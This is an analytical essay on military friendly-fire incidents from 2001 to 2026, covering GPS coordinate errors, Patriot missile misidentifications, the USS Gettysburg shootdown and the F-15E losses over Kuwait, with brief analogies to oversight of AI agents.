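The coordinates would not have looked odd either. Fox was right that the positions of a controller and a target 1,000 metres away look much alike, but the difference is larger than the "one second" Fox gave. One second of latitude is about 31 metres, so a target 1,000 metres to the south would differ by about 32 seconds, and one two kilometres to the south by about 65 seconds, or just over a minute. The degrees would probably be the same, and a navigator who did not already know where the controller was would have no reason to question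 the last few digits.

### Checks that could have caught the error

The most direct check would have been to compare the target with known friendly positions. Let *D* be the distance from the proposed target to the nearest friendly unit, *R* the distance within which the bomb endangers people, and *E* the combined uncertainty in the two positions. If *D* is smaller than *R* + *E*, the crew should stop and ask. On 5 December *D* was almost zero. Even a map with the 200-metre error that the Army later allowed on its tracking map would have let the crew distinguish the hilltop from a cave two kilometres away.

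The check would have needed the current friendly position, though. According to ARSOF History, the headquarters in Uzbekistan ordered the force on 4 December to withdraw half a mile. The force then lost radio contact with headquarters for three and a half hours and pulled back without being able to verify the order. A map that still showed their old position would have been about 800 metres wrong, and a check with a 500-metre safety margin could have passed the hilltop as a safe target.

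A check of this kind must also allow some strikes near friendly troops. Lambeth notes that air controllers in Afghanistan sometimes called in precision weapons dangerously close to American ground forces because the enemy was that close. If every such request set off the same alarm, crews would learn to dismiss it. The check should require confirmation when the target is merely near a friendly unit, and block the strike when the two positions are the same, unless the controller explicitly says that the enemy has overrun the position.

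The navigator asked for confirmation, but repeating coordinates only tests whether the listener heard them correctly, and the navigator had. A more useful reply would have described the target in relation to the controller, for example "a cave, two and a half kilometres south of me". The standard American briefing for an air strike near friendly troops has a line for their direction and distance from the target. In Fox's account, the navigator and the controller discussed only the coordinates.

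Such a description works best when the controller bases it on direct observation. Fox and others on the hilltop could see that the cave was far to the south. If the controller had instead taken the distance from the same device after the battery change, it might have been missing or zero, which should alert a careful listener. But a device that failed in another way could give a plausible distance that matched its own wrong coordinates. Because both errors would come from the same fault (a common-cause failure), the match would not be evidence that the coordinates were correct.

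The F-18 crews had found the cave and bombed it shortly before, so they had another independent view of the target. If anyone had compared their target with the new coordinates, the gap of about two kilometres would have shown that one of the two was wrong.

The device could also have prevented the error by labeling its own position, or by leaving the target field blank until the user entered a new target. The full set of coordinates looked like a finished answer, and a blank field would have forced the controller to redo the calculation. A label would have helped less, because the controller was reading the numbers aloud and could have left it out. In a digital message, the label could be sent with the position, as long as the software did not copy the sender's position into the target field.

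The device's design was risky because it relied on the user to remember that the number on the screen had changed its meaning after a battery change. Batteries run out in every war, often when the user is tired or under fire. ARSOF History calls this a "technological quirk", which is too mild for a design that could put the user's own position where a target had been. More training might well have helped too. The controller belonged to a tactical air control party, a type of Air Force team whose members the Los Angeles Times ranks a level below the more seasoned combat controllers. Fox recalled that two new controllers were on duty while the most experienced one slept after a long shift.

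Software can compare positions almost instantly, so an AI agent could run the first of these checks on every request if it received the controller's position and the target's position as separate entries. An agent that received only one set of coordinates, marked "target", would have no more information than the navigator had.

### What changed afterwards

The US armed forces replaced the PLGR, their standard handheld GPS receiver at the time, with the DAGR. In the U.S. Air Force article *GPS helps warfighters track 'bad guys'*, a programme official says the DAGR is lighter, easier to use and quicker to pick up satellites, and needs fewer batteries. The Army had fielded 31,000 of them by the time of the article. An easier device that needs fewer batteries may make this slip less likely, but none of these improvements would by itself stop a controller from sending the wrong position.

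The more relevant change was the effort to show pilots where friendly troops were. The October 2004 trial sent Marine positions over Link 16 to cockpit displays, where a pilot could in principle have seen that a proposed target lay on top of a friendly icon. In 2001 the B-52 crew relied on the controller for the target's position and apparently had no separate display that would have shown the error.

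These changes did not quickly solve the wider problem. Rasmussen (2007), a US Navy commander writing a thesis at a military staff college, concluded that the services had yet to make mistaken attacks on friendly forces and non-combatants less likely, despite considerable effort since the 1991 Gulf War. This conclusion covers far more than misread coordinates, so it does not show that the new receivers or displays failed.

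In June 2014, an air strike by an American B-1B bomber killed five US soldiers and an Afghan soldier, also in southern Afghanistan. The U.S. Air Force's *Investigation report findings released* (2014) attributes the deaths to "communication breakdowns and misunderstandings" between the troops and the aircrew. The details differed from those of 2001, but in both cases the troops and the aircrew were in contact with each other.

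## The 2003 Patriot missile fratricides in Iraq

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, American Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen, and an American fighter pilot fired on a Patriot battery. A Patriot crew sits in a van, sees only symbols on a screen and depends on a computer to identify what they represent, whereas the F-15 pilots of 1994 had looked at the helicopters before attacking.

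A battery consists of a radar, several launchers and the control van, and a battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. The computer classifies each track, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode the crew must authorise each launch, while in automatic mode the system launches unless somebody stops it. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led the laboratory's work on the 2003 shootdowns.

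The batteries were there to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, they had no assigned role against aircraft but could fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence.

### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March, local time, RAF Tornado ZG710, the second of a pair, was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. It had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet, when a Patriot missile hit it. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* names the dead as the pilot, Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, and the navigator, Flight Lieutenant David Williams.

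The fullest public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises an RAF board of inquiry. The board shared information with US Army investigators and had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses. It found that the Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared indicating an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. An IFF query got no response, and the crew fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

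The computer recognised anti-radiation missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. Because its criteria covered the many types available worldwide, they were so broad that a jet descending towards its own runway met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and reflected the known threat from Iraq.

The lack of a reply was one of the criteria for classifying the aircraft as a missile. The crew could easily take the classification and the missing reply for two separate signs of an enemy, but a single broken transponder could explain much of both. The board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the launch.

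The Tornado's transponder had seemed to work. Ground staff tested its Mode 4 before the engines started, and a British air defence unit that regularly checked departing aircraft logged no fault. But the board found no firm evidence that the transponder answered any query during the mission. The navigator had checked the switches at the right times, and the board ruled out the possibility that the navigator had turned it off. The most likely cause was a failed power supply. Investigators found that some power failures might not show up in the cockpit, so the crew may not have known to follow the procedure for returning with a broken transponder.

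The battery's interrogator was working in Mode 4, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted format that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor. Loading them would have helped only if the Tornado could still reply in Mode 1, which it could not have done if a power failure had disabled its whole transponder.

The codes may have been missing because the battery was poorly connected. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had no data link to battalion headquarters and could reach it only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have let the crew recognise the Tornado as friendly without a working IFF. McCarthy, who analysed the shootdown in an MIT thesis, points out that the battery relied on Mode 4 alone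 for identification, and Mode 4 failed.

The board found that the crew had about one minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than 10 seconds, but only in passing, in a sentence about ballistic missiles. The board's figure is more reliable because the board had the recorder and the witness statements. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the track had been a real missile, and the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

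American and British officials emphasised different causes. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command blamed the failed transponder for the misidentification and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. The British defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) also listed the transponder in a statement to Parliament, but added that the Patriot rules of engagement were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed. The British explanation is better because transponders fail in every air campaign, and a failure should not by itself expose an aircraft to its own side's missiles.

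The board found that the Tornado had followed the published speeds and heights for its return. The people who wrote those procedures had not considered where the Patriot batteries were or where their missiles could reach. Early reports had put more of the blame on the aircraft. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, published in July 2003, the Tornado had reportedly missed the zone set aside for returning aircraft and carried a beacon that could not communicate with the air defences.

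### The F-16 and the Patriot battery

On 24 March, the day after a Patriot crew mistook the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, an American F-16 pilot fired an anti-radiation missile at a Patriot battery. According to Central Command's account in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*, the battery's radar had locked on to the F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf, and the missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody. An unnamed defence official explained in Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003) that the radar stood some distance from the main battery.

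Each side had probably taken the other for an enemy. The Defense Science Board reports that the Americans in the air believed the battery was an enemy missile system. According to Government Executive, the battery's crew had left the Patriot on automatic while they took cover, and its radar had wrongly identified the jet as hostile. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* adds that the radar had locked on in preparation for a launch, so that the pilot "averted disaster by firing first". That may be right, but a lock-on shows only that a radar is following an aircraft closely, and none of these accounts establishes that a launch was imminent.

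The pilot had reason to fear a lock-on from any battery. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the RAND analyst Benjamin Lambeth as saying that some allied crews reacted to Patriot radars by releasing chaff (strips that confuse radar), manoeuvring hard and making frantic calls to AWACS aircraft to get the battery to break its lock.

The F-16 pilot could not have used IFF to identify the battery as friendly, because the system lets a battery query an aircraft but not the reverse. The pilot needed to get the locations of friendly batteries from a shared map or a controller.

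The Patriot's error rate depends on whether this incident counts as a Patriot engagement. *Patriot = H.A.L.?* (2004), an article about an investigation by the television programme 60 Minutes, says that Patriots attacked friendly targets in three of 12 uses, or 25 percent. Hawley counts two of 11, or 18 percent. The lower figure is more accurate because the battery near Najaf was hit and launched nothing.

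### The F/A-18 and the false missile

After the loss of the Tornado, some commanders wanted a chance to check targets before their batteries fired again. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. The computer could still track and select targets, but no missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala, in central Iraq, flying back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. In Hawley's account, the Patriot system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, an error that investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference affecting the radar. The tactical director at the battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director only wanted the batteries to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that they were in automatic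 mode against ballistic missiles. The system fired as soon as a launcher was ready.

The interceptor was a PAC-3, which destroys its target by hitting it and switches on its own seeker as it gets close. There was no ballistic missile, and the seeker found one of the F/A-18s instead. The interceptor hit the aircraft and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

The standby arrangement prevented accidental launches only as long as nobody needed the launchers. The director wanted the launchers to be ready but wait for permission to fire. Automatic mode didn't allow this, so an order to prepare had the same effect as an order to fire. An AI agent could make the same mistake if it sent a routine preparatory command without checking which mode somebody else had set.

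Central Command gave a different account in a summary described in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). One battery mistook the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and reported it to the command centre, which designated the jet's flight path as a missile track. Seconds later, another battery nearer the front made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery and the unit it was defending. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles.

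The two accounts disagree about what was on the screens and what the order meant. In Central Command's version, soldiers misidentified a real aircraft and deliberately fired at it. In Hawley's version, the target was fictitious, the aircraft happened to be nearby, and nobody at the headquarters meant to fire yet.

As the Post noted, Central Command's summary did not explain how operators could have mistaken a plane for a much faster missile. Hawley's version removes that problem, because if the track was false, the operators did not need to mistake the plane for anything. But Hawley published this version 14 years after the event, and Hawley's 2007 report says that the F/A-18 "was misclassified as a tactical ballistic missile", which is closer to Central Command's wording, though the phrase may just be shorthand. Members of the Defense Science Board heard briefings on the friendly-fire incidents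 at three meetings and a further assessment of the F/A-18 case at a later one, and the board warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

Postol, in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, proposes a mechanism that could reconcile much of the two accounts. Postol, a professor at MIT, suggests that two similar radars tracking the same aircraft can create a ghost. A radar calculates distance from the time between sending a pulse and receiving its echo. If it receives the echo of the other radar's pulse and treats it as its own, it uses the wrong starting time. The resulting error in distance is

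(*c* × *Δt* + *ΔR*) / 2

where *c* is the speed of light, *Δt* the time between the two radars' pulses, and *ΔR* the difference between the aircraft's distances from the two radars. Light travels 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so even a tiny *Δt* puts the ghost kilometres from the aircraft. If *Δt* changes from pulse to pulse, the ghost also moves at a speed that has little to do with the aircraft's, and it could look like a missile.

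On this hypothesis, the F/A-18 was real but the missile was not. Interference between the two batteries' radars could have made both detect a false target, so their agreement would have been a common-cause failure. Postol's title presents this as a guess. Even on Central Command's account, though, the agreement was weak evidence, because two batteries of the same type, running similar software and tracking the same aircraft, are likely to make the same mistake.

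Other evidence suggests that false tracks were common. Robert Riggs, a television reporter embedded with a Patriot battery, told 60 Minutes that operators kept seeing false ballistic missiles. Sometimes nothing was there, and at other times it was an American aircraft. The errors that Hawley and Central Command describe therefore both seem to have occurred during the war, whichever one caused White's death.

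The disagreement about the order is harder to resolve. Hawley calls the director's words "tantamount to an order to engage", so a short official summary might have recorded them as a launch order. Or the headquarters may have ordered a launch, and Hawley's sources may have remembered it more charitably.

Hawley also reports that an Army board recommended that a general reprimand the tactical director, who had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley thought the recommendation showed hindsight bias, because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

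### 41,000 flights and nine missiles

In the 30 days that the Defense Science Board examined, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. The board puts the ratio of friendly aircraft to enemy targets at 4,000 to 1, though dividing the two numbers gives nearly 4,600. It judged eight engagements successful and the ninth a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or loss of life. The board called the missile defence a substantial success overall.

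Two of the 11 targets that Patriots engaged were friendly aircraft, although Patriots shot down only about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties. The board estimated that, with more than 60 Patriot fire units deployed, there were millions of occasions on which a unit could observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely failure could be expected to happen somewhere.

The ratio of flights to missiles mattered because the Patriot did not reliably distinguish jets from falling missiles. If it had, 41,000 sorties would not have been a problem. The ratio also mattered because the system was designed for heavy missile attacks, in which a slow response is the greater danger, whereas nearly everything in the sky over Iraq was friendly.

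### Competing explanations

The Defense Science Board's first complaint was that Mode 4 of the IFF system had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix it. Government Executive describes an Army briefing that reached the same conclusion and added that transponders could become overloaded with queries. Earlier exercises had given warnings about Patriot in particular. According to the Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, Patriots targeted friendly aircraft twice in an exercise in March 2000 and again carried out simulated attacks on friendly forces in April 2002.

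Poor IFF explains much of the Tornado shootdown, but much less of the F/A-18 shootdown. Neither Hawley nor the Post's account of the official summary mentions a fault in White's transponder. If Hawley is right about the false track, a query aimed at the supposed missile would have gone unanswered because nothing was there.

Isolation is another possible explanation. The board wrote that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone", because the links between air defence systems, and the means of matching their tracks, did not yet exist. The Army urged in its briefing that "every effort must be made to avoid autonomous fire units". This fits the Tornado case, in which an AWACS or a headquarters might have known that a pair of British jets was coming home. But in Central Command's account of the F/A-18 case, the two batteries and the command centre were in contact, which made them more confident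 in a mistake. A battery gains little from a link to another battery with the same kind of radar and the same software, and far more from a link to somebody who knows the flight schedule.

Hawley puts most of the blame on the way the Army used automation. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. Lower airspace is far more crowded and ambiguous. Early studies, some of them Hawley's, found the mode's rules too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning that they failed in unusual cases, and the Army at first told crews not to use the mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, however, Iraqi ballistic missiles came too fast for semi-automatic control, so crews used automatic mode. Its apparent success made the Army complacent, and the Army then reduced the experience and training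 of its crews.

Michael Vane, the general in charge of the Army's air defence school, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." The laboratory concluded that this was largely the wrong thing to ask of people. People who watch a machine that is nearly always right tend to stop checking it and lose the familiarity they need to take over when it goes wrong. Hawley had made much the same argument in a 1992 paper, well before the fratricides. He concedes that such research is good at predicting what kinds of errors people will make but poor at predicting when or how often.

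How far automation was to blame depends partly on the unresolved facts of the F/A-18 case. According to the Ministry of Defence, the Patriot crew chose to fire at the Tornado. The system had labelled the aircraft wrongly, and the Army's training encouraged the crew to believe the label. Hawley says the system fired at the F/A-18 when nobody intended it to, whereas Central Command says people ordered that launch too. If Central Command is right, forbidding automatic launches would have saved neither aircraft, although more sceptical crews might have saved both.

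There was also a good reason to automate, because crews had roughly 90 seconds to detect and engage the FROG-7, a short-range Iraqi missile, according to the Arms Control Association. Hawley accepts that people could not keep up with a mass missile attack and supports a high level of automation against one. The disagreement is over whether the Army should have used automation so freely in a war with few missiles and thousands of friendly flights.

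Ding, a political scientist, argues in *Machine Failing* (2024) that the way the Pentagon buys software leaves known dangers in place. In the usual "waterfall" process, officials and contractors fix the requirements at the start, and soldiers try out the product near the end, when changes are expensive. Operational tests had shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or included it in crew training. The Tornado case strongly supports Ding's argument, because the Patriot crew had not been trained to recognise false alarms and so had no particular reason to suspect one.

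Ding may concede too much in saying that the false track in the F/A-18 case would have been hard to foresee. The Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* records that an Army official admitted in 1992 that stray signals from AWACS aircraft, jamming pods, airport radars and other sources had caused accidental Patriot launches in the first week of the 1991 war. The page attributes the problem to software flaws and to a design that left the back of the radar open to such signals. Postol describes a different mechanism, but after 1991 the developers knew that outside signals could produce phantom targets and that Patriots might fire at them.

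The arguments for the acquisition and automation explanations are less independent than they look, because Ding relies heavily on Hawley's writings and interviews with him. Faulty acquisition also does not explain why the battery's communications equipment was still in transit.

In the Tornado shootdown, the broad criteria for classifying a target as a missile probably mattered most. A failed transponder, missing codes and late equipment are routine problems in a war, but under those criteria they became a reason to fire. In the F/A-18 shootdown, the main failure was that nobody could quickly check an apparent missile against evidence from sources other than the batteries' own radars.

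### Fixes and recurring errors

After White's death, the Air Force, which had operational control over the batteries, required them to get its permission for each launch, even in self-defence. According to Hawley, this in effect took Patriot out of the war, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to request permission. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the rule was never tested against one. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

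The Army later replaced the standby arrangement with a setting called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). The launchers stay ready, but the operators must explicitly consent before the system engages a track. This setting would have prevented the unintended launch of 2 April, as Hawley describes it, but not the loss of the Tornado, because the operators who shot it down did consent. The Defense Science Board called for more operator control, but Ding argues that even experienced operators would have had too little time and information to overrule the system's classifications.

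The head of RAF Strike Command made two recommendations that dealt more directly with the hidden transponder fault. He called for every aircraft to exchange an IFF query and reply with a control authority after take-off, and for a cockpit warning that covered every kind of transponder failure. The airborne check might well have caught the Tornado's fault hours before the aircraft was shot down. Mode 5 would not have helped, because a transponder without power cannot answer even the final query.

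The Defense Science Board also recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft. These corridors do not rely on electronics, but pilots must know the route and battery crews must know that it exists. In the Tornado's case, route planners and missile defence planners had not coordinated well enough.

In 2006, the Army tested new software meant to correct many of the problems of 2003, along with a new command post that involved more people in the decision to fire. Hawley, whose laboratory took part, reports that simulated fratricides were still "all-too-frequent", as were conditions that lead to them, such as lost tracks, wrongly matched tracks and broken network links. The soldiers in the test had not reached their training goals, so the results are not a fair measure of the software alone. But the Army's own evaluators concluded that the new version demanded more skill than its training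 standard provided, and the Pentagon's chief tester reached the same conclusion about a later test.

The Army changed its training to include cases like those of 2003 and to teach crews how to question the computer's labels. But the courses did not become much longer, and the Army still moved soldiers on before they had mastered the job. In 2017, Hawley wrote that tests of new Patriot software still produced the same kinds of incident, especially when events did not go as planned.

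## Friendly aircraft shot down in the Red Sea and the Iran war, 2024 to 2026

In the two years to December 2026, American and allied forces brought down five American fighter jets by mistake. A US Navy cruiser shot down one over the Red Sea, and Kuwaiti forces shot down three over Kuwait. According to a preliminary finding, another American aircraft caused the loss of the fifth near the Strait of Hormuz. All nine people aboard the jets survived. Much more is known about the first loss than the others because the Navy has published its investigation of it.

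### USS Gettysburg before the shootdown

The cruiser USS Gettysburg ran air defence for the strike group of the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman. In December 2024 the group was in the Red Sea to fight the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen that had been firing drones and missiles at ships. Like the Patriot crews of 2003, the sailors in the cruiser's combat information centre saw aircraft only as symbols on a screen.

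The Navy heavily redacted its investigation before releasing it (Breaking Defense, 2025), so much of what is known comes from journalists' quotations. Air Force Times gives the fullest timeline, which places the shootdown just before midnight Greenwich time on 21 December, early on 22 December in the Red Sea.

For weeks beforehand, the two systems that mark friendly aircraft had kept failing. Link 16 had regular outages, and the strike group did little about a series of IFF breakdowns. Sailors quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* said that some IFF replies on the screen were out of date, some Mode 5 replies did not appear, and others did not match the data from Cooperative Engagement Capability, a network that pools radar measurements from several ships and aircraft. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super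 Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) cites an account of the report that puts the average at 11 breakdowns a day.

Intermittent IFF faults are in some ways more dangerous than a complete failure. A crew soon notices if IFF never marks anyone as a friend, but goes on trusting it if it works most of the time.

The Gettysburg's crew also had little experience working with the rest of the group. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with it. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), a joint exercise planned for ten days was cut to two because the American east coast had too few refuelling ships. The cruiser reached the Red Sea on 18 December, three days before the shootdown.

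At about 5 p.m. on 21 December, the group launched its first strikes on Houthi targets in Yemen. The Gettysburg had taken no part in planning them, and its crew did not understand when the jets would leave or how they would return. About an hour after the launch, Link 16 went down and stayed down until just after 9 p.m. The Houthis fired back sooner than expected, so commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. This surprised the cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, who called superiors to object. When the jets returned, some radio messages went unacknowledged, and sailors on the Gettysburg came to believe that all friendly aircraft had landed. The AWACS crew of 1994 had made a similar assumption about the Black Hawks.

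Link 16 was running again more than two hours before the cruiser fired, so the outage alone cannot explain the shots, though it may have made the crew lose track of who was still in the air. The investigators also list a separate fault in the Link 16 messages in which each aircraft reports its own position and identity. Such messages can fail to reach the operator's screen even when the network is running.

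Then several things went wrong at about the same time. A new shift took over in the combat information centre. One of the ship's helicopters came in to land, and the crew had to reduce the main radar's coverage until shortly before the shots. IFF was malfunctioning, and so was the radar of the E-2D Hawkeye surveillance aircraft. The returning jets appeared on the cruiser's screens as "unknown", and the crew mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles. A jet landing on a carrier flies towards the ships, as an anti-ship missile would. The Tornado of 2003 had resembled a missile for much the same reason.

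### Two missiles and a late order

At 11.25 p.m. the Gettysburg fired an SM-2 missile at an F/A-18F that had been refuelling other jets and was about to land. The two crew members watched the missile climb and at first thought it was meant for a drone. They ejected when it turned towards them, and the missile destroyed the aircraft.

The cruiser Gettysburg fired at a second F/A-18F after 92 seconds, according to WVTF (2025), a public radio station in Virginia. This jet had recently taken fuel from the first. Its pilot lit the afterburners and was about to eject, but saw the missile's motor burn out and waited. The missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet and fell into the sea. The cruiser's crew had also targeted a third jet, but somebody aboard yelled "abort" before they fired.

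A military lawyer elsewhere in the strike group was among the first to see that something was wrong. At 11.25 the lawyer noticed friendly blue symbols on what the group had treated as a cruise missile. A voice on the radio then said, "Stop shooting at us." The strike group's battle watch captain, who was following the fight for the admiral, could have ordered the cruiser to stop, but the investigation found that this officer gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes.

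By then the shout of "abort" had already saved the third jet, so the order would have mattered most in the 92 seconds between the two launches. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that the investigators thought the admiral should have stopped the second shot. But an order might not have stopped it. TWZ describes the crew as ignoring or not hearing calls to cease fire.

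The Navy calls this arrangement command by negation, meaning that a subordinate commander may act unless a superior objects. It allows a quick defence against missiles, but a superior who is confused or distracted in effect approves the next shot by not objecting. A person who supervises an AI agent only by veto would have the same problem, probably with much less than 92 seconds to act.

### The belief that the equipment worked

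Investigators traced the error to "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working properly, and to distractions in the combat information centre. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the sailors who had just come on duty did not know about the IFF malfunction. Earlier failures had not been properly reported up the chain of command.

The belief mattered because a missing friendly reply is strong evidence only if the equipment would have shown one. In the earlier example, with equal numbers of friendly and hostile aircraft and IFF failing for 2 percent of the friendly ones, the probability that a silent aircraft was hostile was 1 / 1.02, or about 98 percent. If the system is down, it marks no friendly aircraft and the probability stays at 50 percent, but a silent aircraft looks the same on the screen. A crew that allowed for a one-in-four chance that IFF was down would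 expect it to miss 26.5 percent of friendly aircraft (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.02). The probability that a silent aircraft was hostile would then be 1 / 1.265, or about 79 percent, leaving roughly a one-in-five chance that it was friendly.

The Gettysburg's crew expected no friendly aircraft because they thought every friendly jet had landed. The IFF equipment should have corrected them, but it showed no friendly aircraft either, so their belief and their trust in IFF reinforced each other.

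The lack of a Link 16 position may have looked like further confirmation that the aircraft was not friendly. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who had commanded three cruisers with the same Aegis weapon system, disputes that it was independent evidence. His Station HYPO commentary, *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, was written before the investigation came out and relies on unnamed people who knew parts of the story. According to the commentary, Mode 5 replies, Link 16 position reports, and electronic warfare reports, which can identify an aircraft by its radar emissions, kept getting stuck in one part of the ship's software. If that is right, one fault could remove three signs of a friendly aircraft at once. This would be a common-cause failure in which evidence goes missing, rather than one in which several sources agree on a wrong answer.

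The investigation supports part of this, since it lists faults in both IFF and Link 16 position messages, and its witnesses described missing Mode 5 replies. A Navy official told reporters that the IFF software problem was "not just a cruiser issue" but existed "across the board". The claim about a single piece of software still rests on Eyer's sources.

Eyer also writes that Aegis automatically sends a Mode 5 query before any shot and will not fire at an aircraft that gives a valid reply. After the 2013 exercise, DOT&E had wanted Aegis to make better use of this kind of final query. But the query cannot protect a friendly aircraft whose reply doesn't reach the weapon system. According to Eyer, at least one operator received a friendly reply from the F/A-18F before the helicopter landing. When the radar picked up the jet again afterwards, the crew labelled it a missile. If this account is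 right, the ship had better evidence about the jet than the label on the screen, but lost that evidence when the track was interrupted.

A crew could test its IFF by checking for replies from aircraft it already knows to be friendly. If these also show no reply, the fault is probably in the ship. The crew would have to repeat the test often, because the Gettysburg's faults were intermittent. An AI agent also needs data on whether the interrogator is working, because it could not tell a silent aircraft from a broken interrogator if both were recorded as "no reply".

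### How much the equipment explains

The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown to a lack of joint training, of "forceful backup" on the cruiser (sailors speaking up firmly when something seems wrong) and of cohesion across the group. It does not mention equipment faults. The Aviationist goes further and writes that no mechanical failures contributed, which is hard to reconcile with the IFF and radar malfunctions described in the same article. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at RAND, told Task & Purpose that because of faults in IFF and position reporting, the ship was not tracking aircraft properly and might misidentify them.

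The investigators nevertheless had good reasons to blame people. They found that sailors across the group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". The lawyer's screen supports this finding, since it showed blue symbols where the cruiser's crew saw a missile. The Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* quotes the investigators' judgment that the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also wrote that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that the team could not help restore it. Some of the sailors had been on duty for more than nine hours.

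The faults explain why the jets were unidentified, but not why the crew decided they were missiles or why it fired again a minute and a half later. The orders in force that night may be part of the reason. Eyer writes that ships under attack were to kill anything "not positively identified as friendly". Under such an order, every IFF failure makes returning friendly aircraft possible targets. Commanders should therefore relax the order or require another check whenever they doubt the equipment, which they can do only if someone tells them about the faults.

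Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted some of the blame for having "failed to effectively assess the total risk" in the strike group. Hodges gave up command in January 2025, which The Washington Times describes as the end of a standard two-year tour. Air Force Times writes that the Navy "relieved" Hodges, which could suggest a dismissal. The Navy says it took action against those involved but has not disclosed what action. It has started 15 training initiatives, and the admiral who oversaw the investigation recommended sending the report to dozens of units and commands.

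In December 2024, Fortune (2024) asked how a cruiser could mistake an F/A-18 for an enemy when the ships of a group share radar and radio links. The Navy published an answer almost a year later. An explanation of the losses in the Iran war may take as long.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

The war between Iran and the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. Soon afterwards, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait, an American ally. According to US Central Command's official statement, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), this happened at 11.03 p.m. Eastern time on 1 March (7.03 a.m. on 2 March in Kuwait), when "Kuwaiti air defenses" shot the jets down by mistake during combat that included attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely, and Kuwait acknowledged the incident.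 Janes, a defence publisher, noted that neither government identified the unit that fired or said where it had fired.

On 3 March, The Wall Street Journal reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter had shot down the three F-15s, citing three people familiar with initial reports. Early rumours had pointed to a missile battery on the ground. One of the three people, an American official, said that a single pilot had fired three missiles, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Kuwaiti pilot accidentally downs three US F-15s over Kuwait* (2026). Another said that Iranian drones had entered Kuwaiti airspace shortly before. One drone had hit an operations centre at a commercial port and killed six American service members, and Kuwaiti officials were on edge.

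Despite the number of news stories, there is little other evidence that a fighter was responsible. Yim (2026) repeated the Journal's report in a brief for Reuters but could not immediately verify it. TWZ thought the damage to one of the jets made an attack from the air plausible, but could not confirm the report either.

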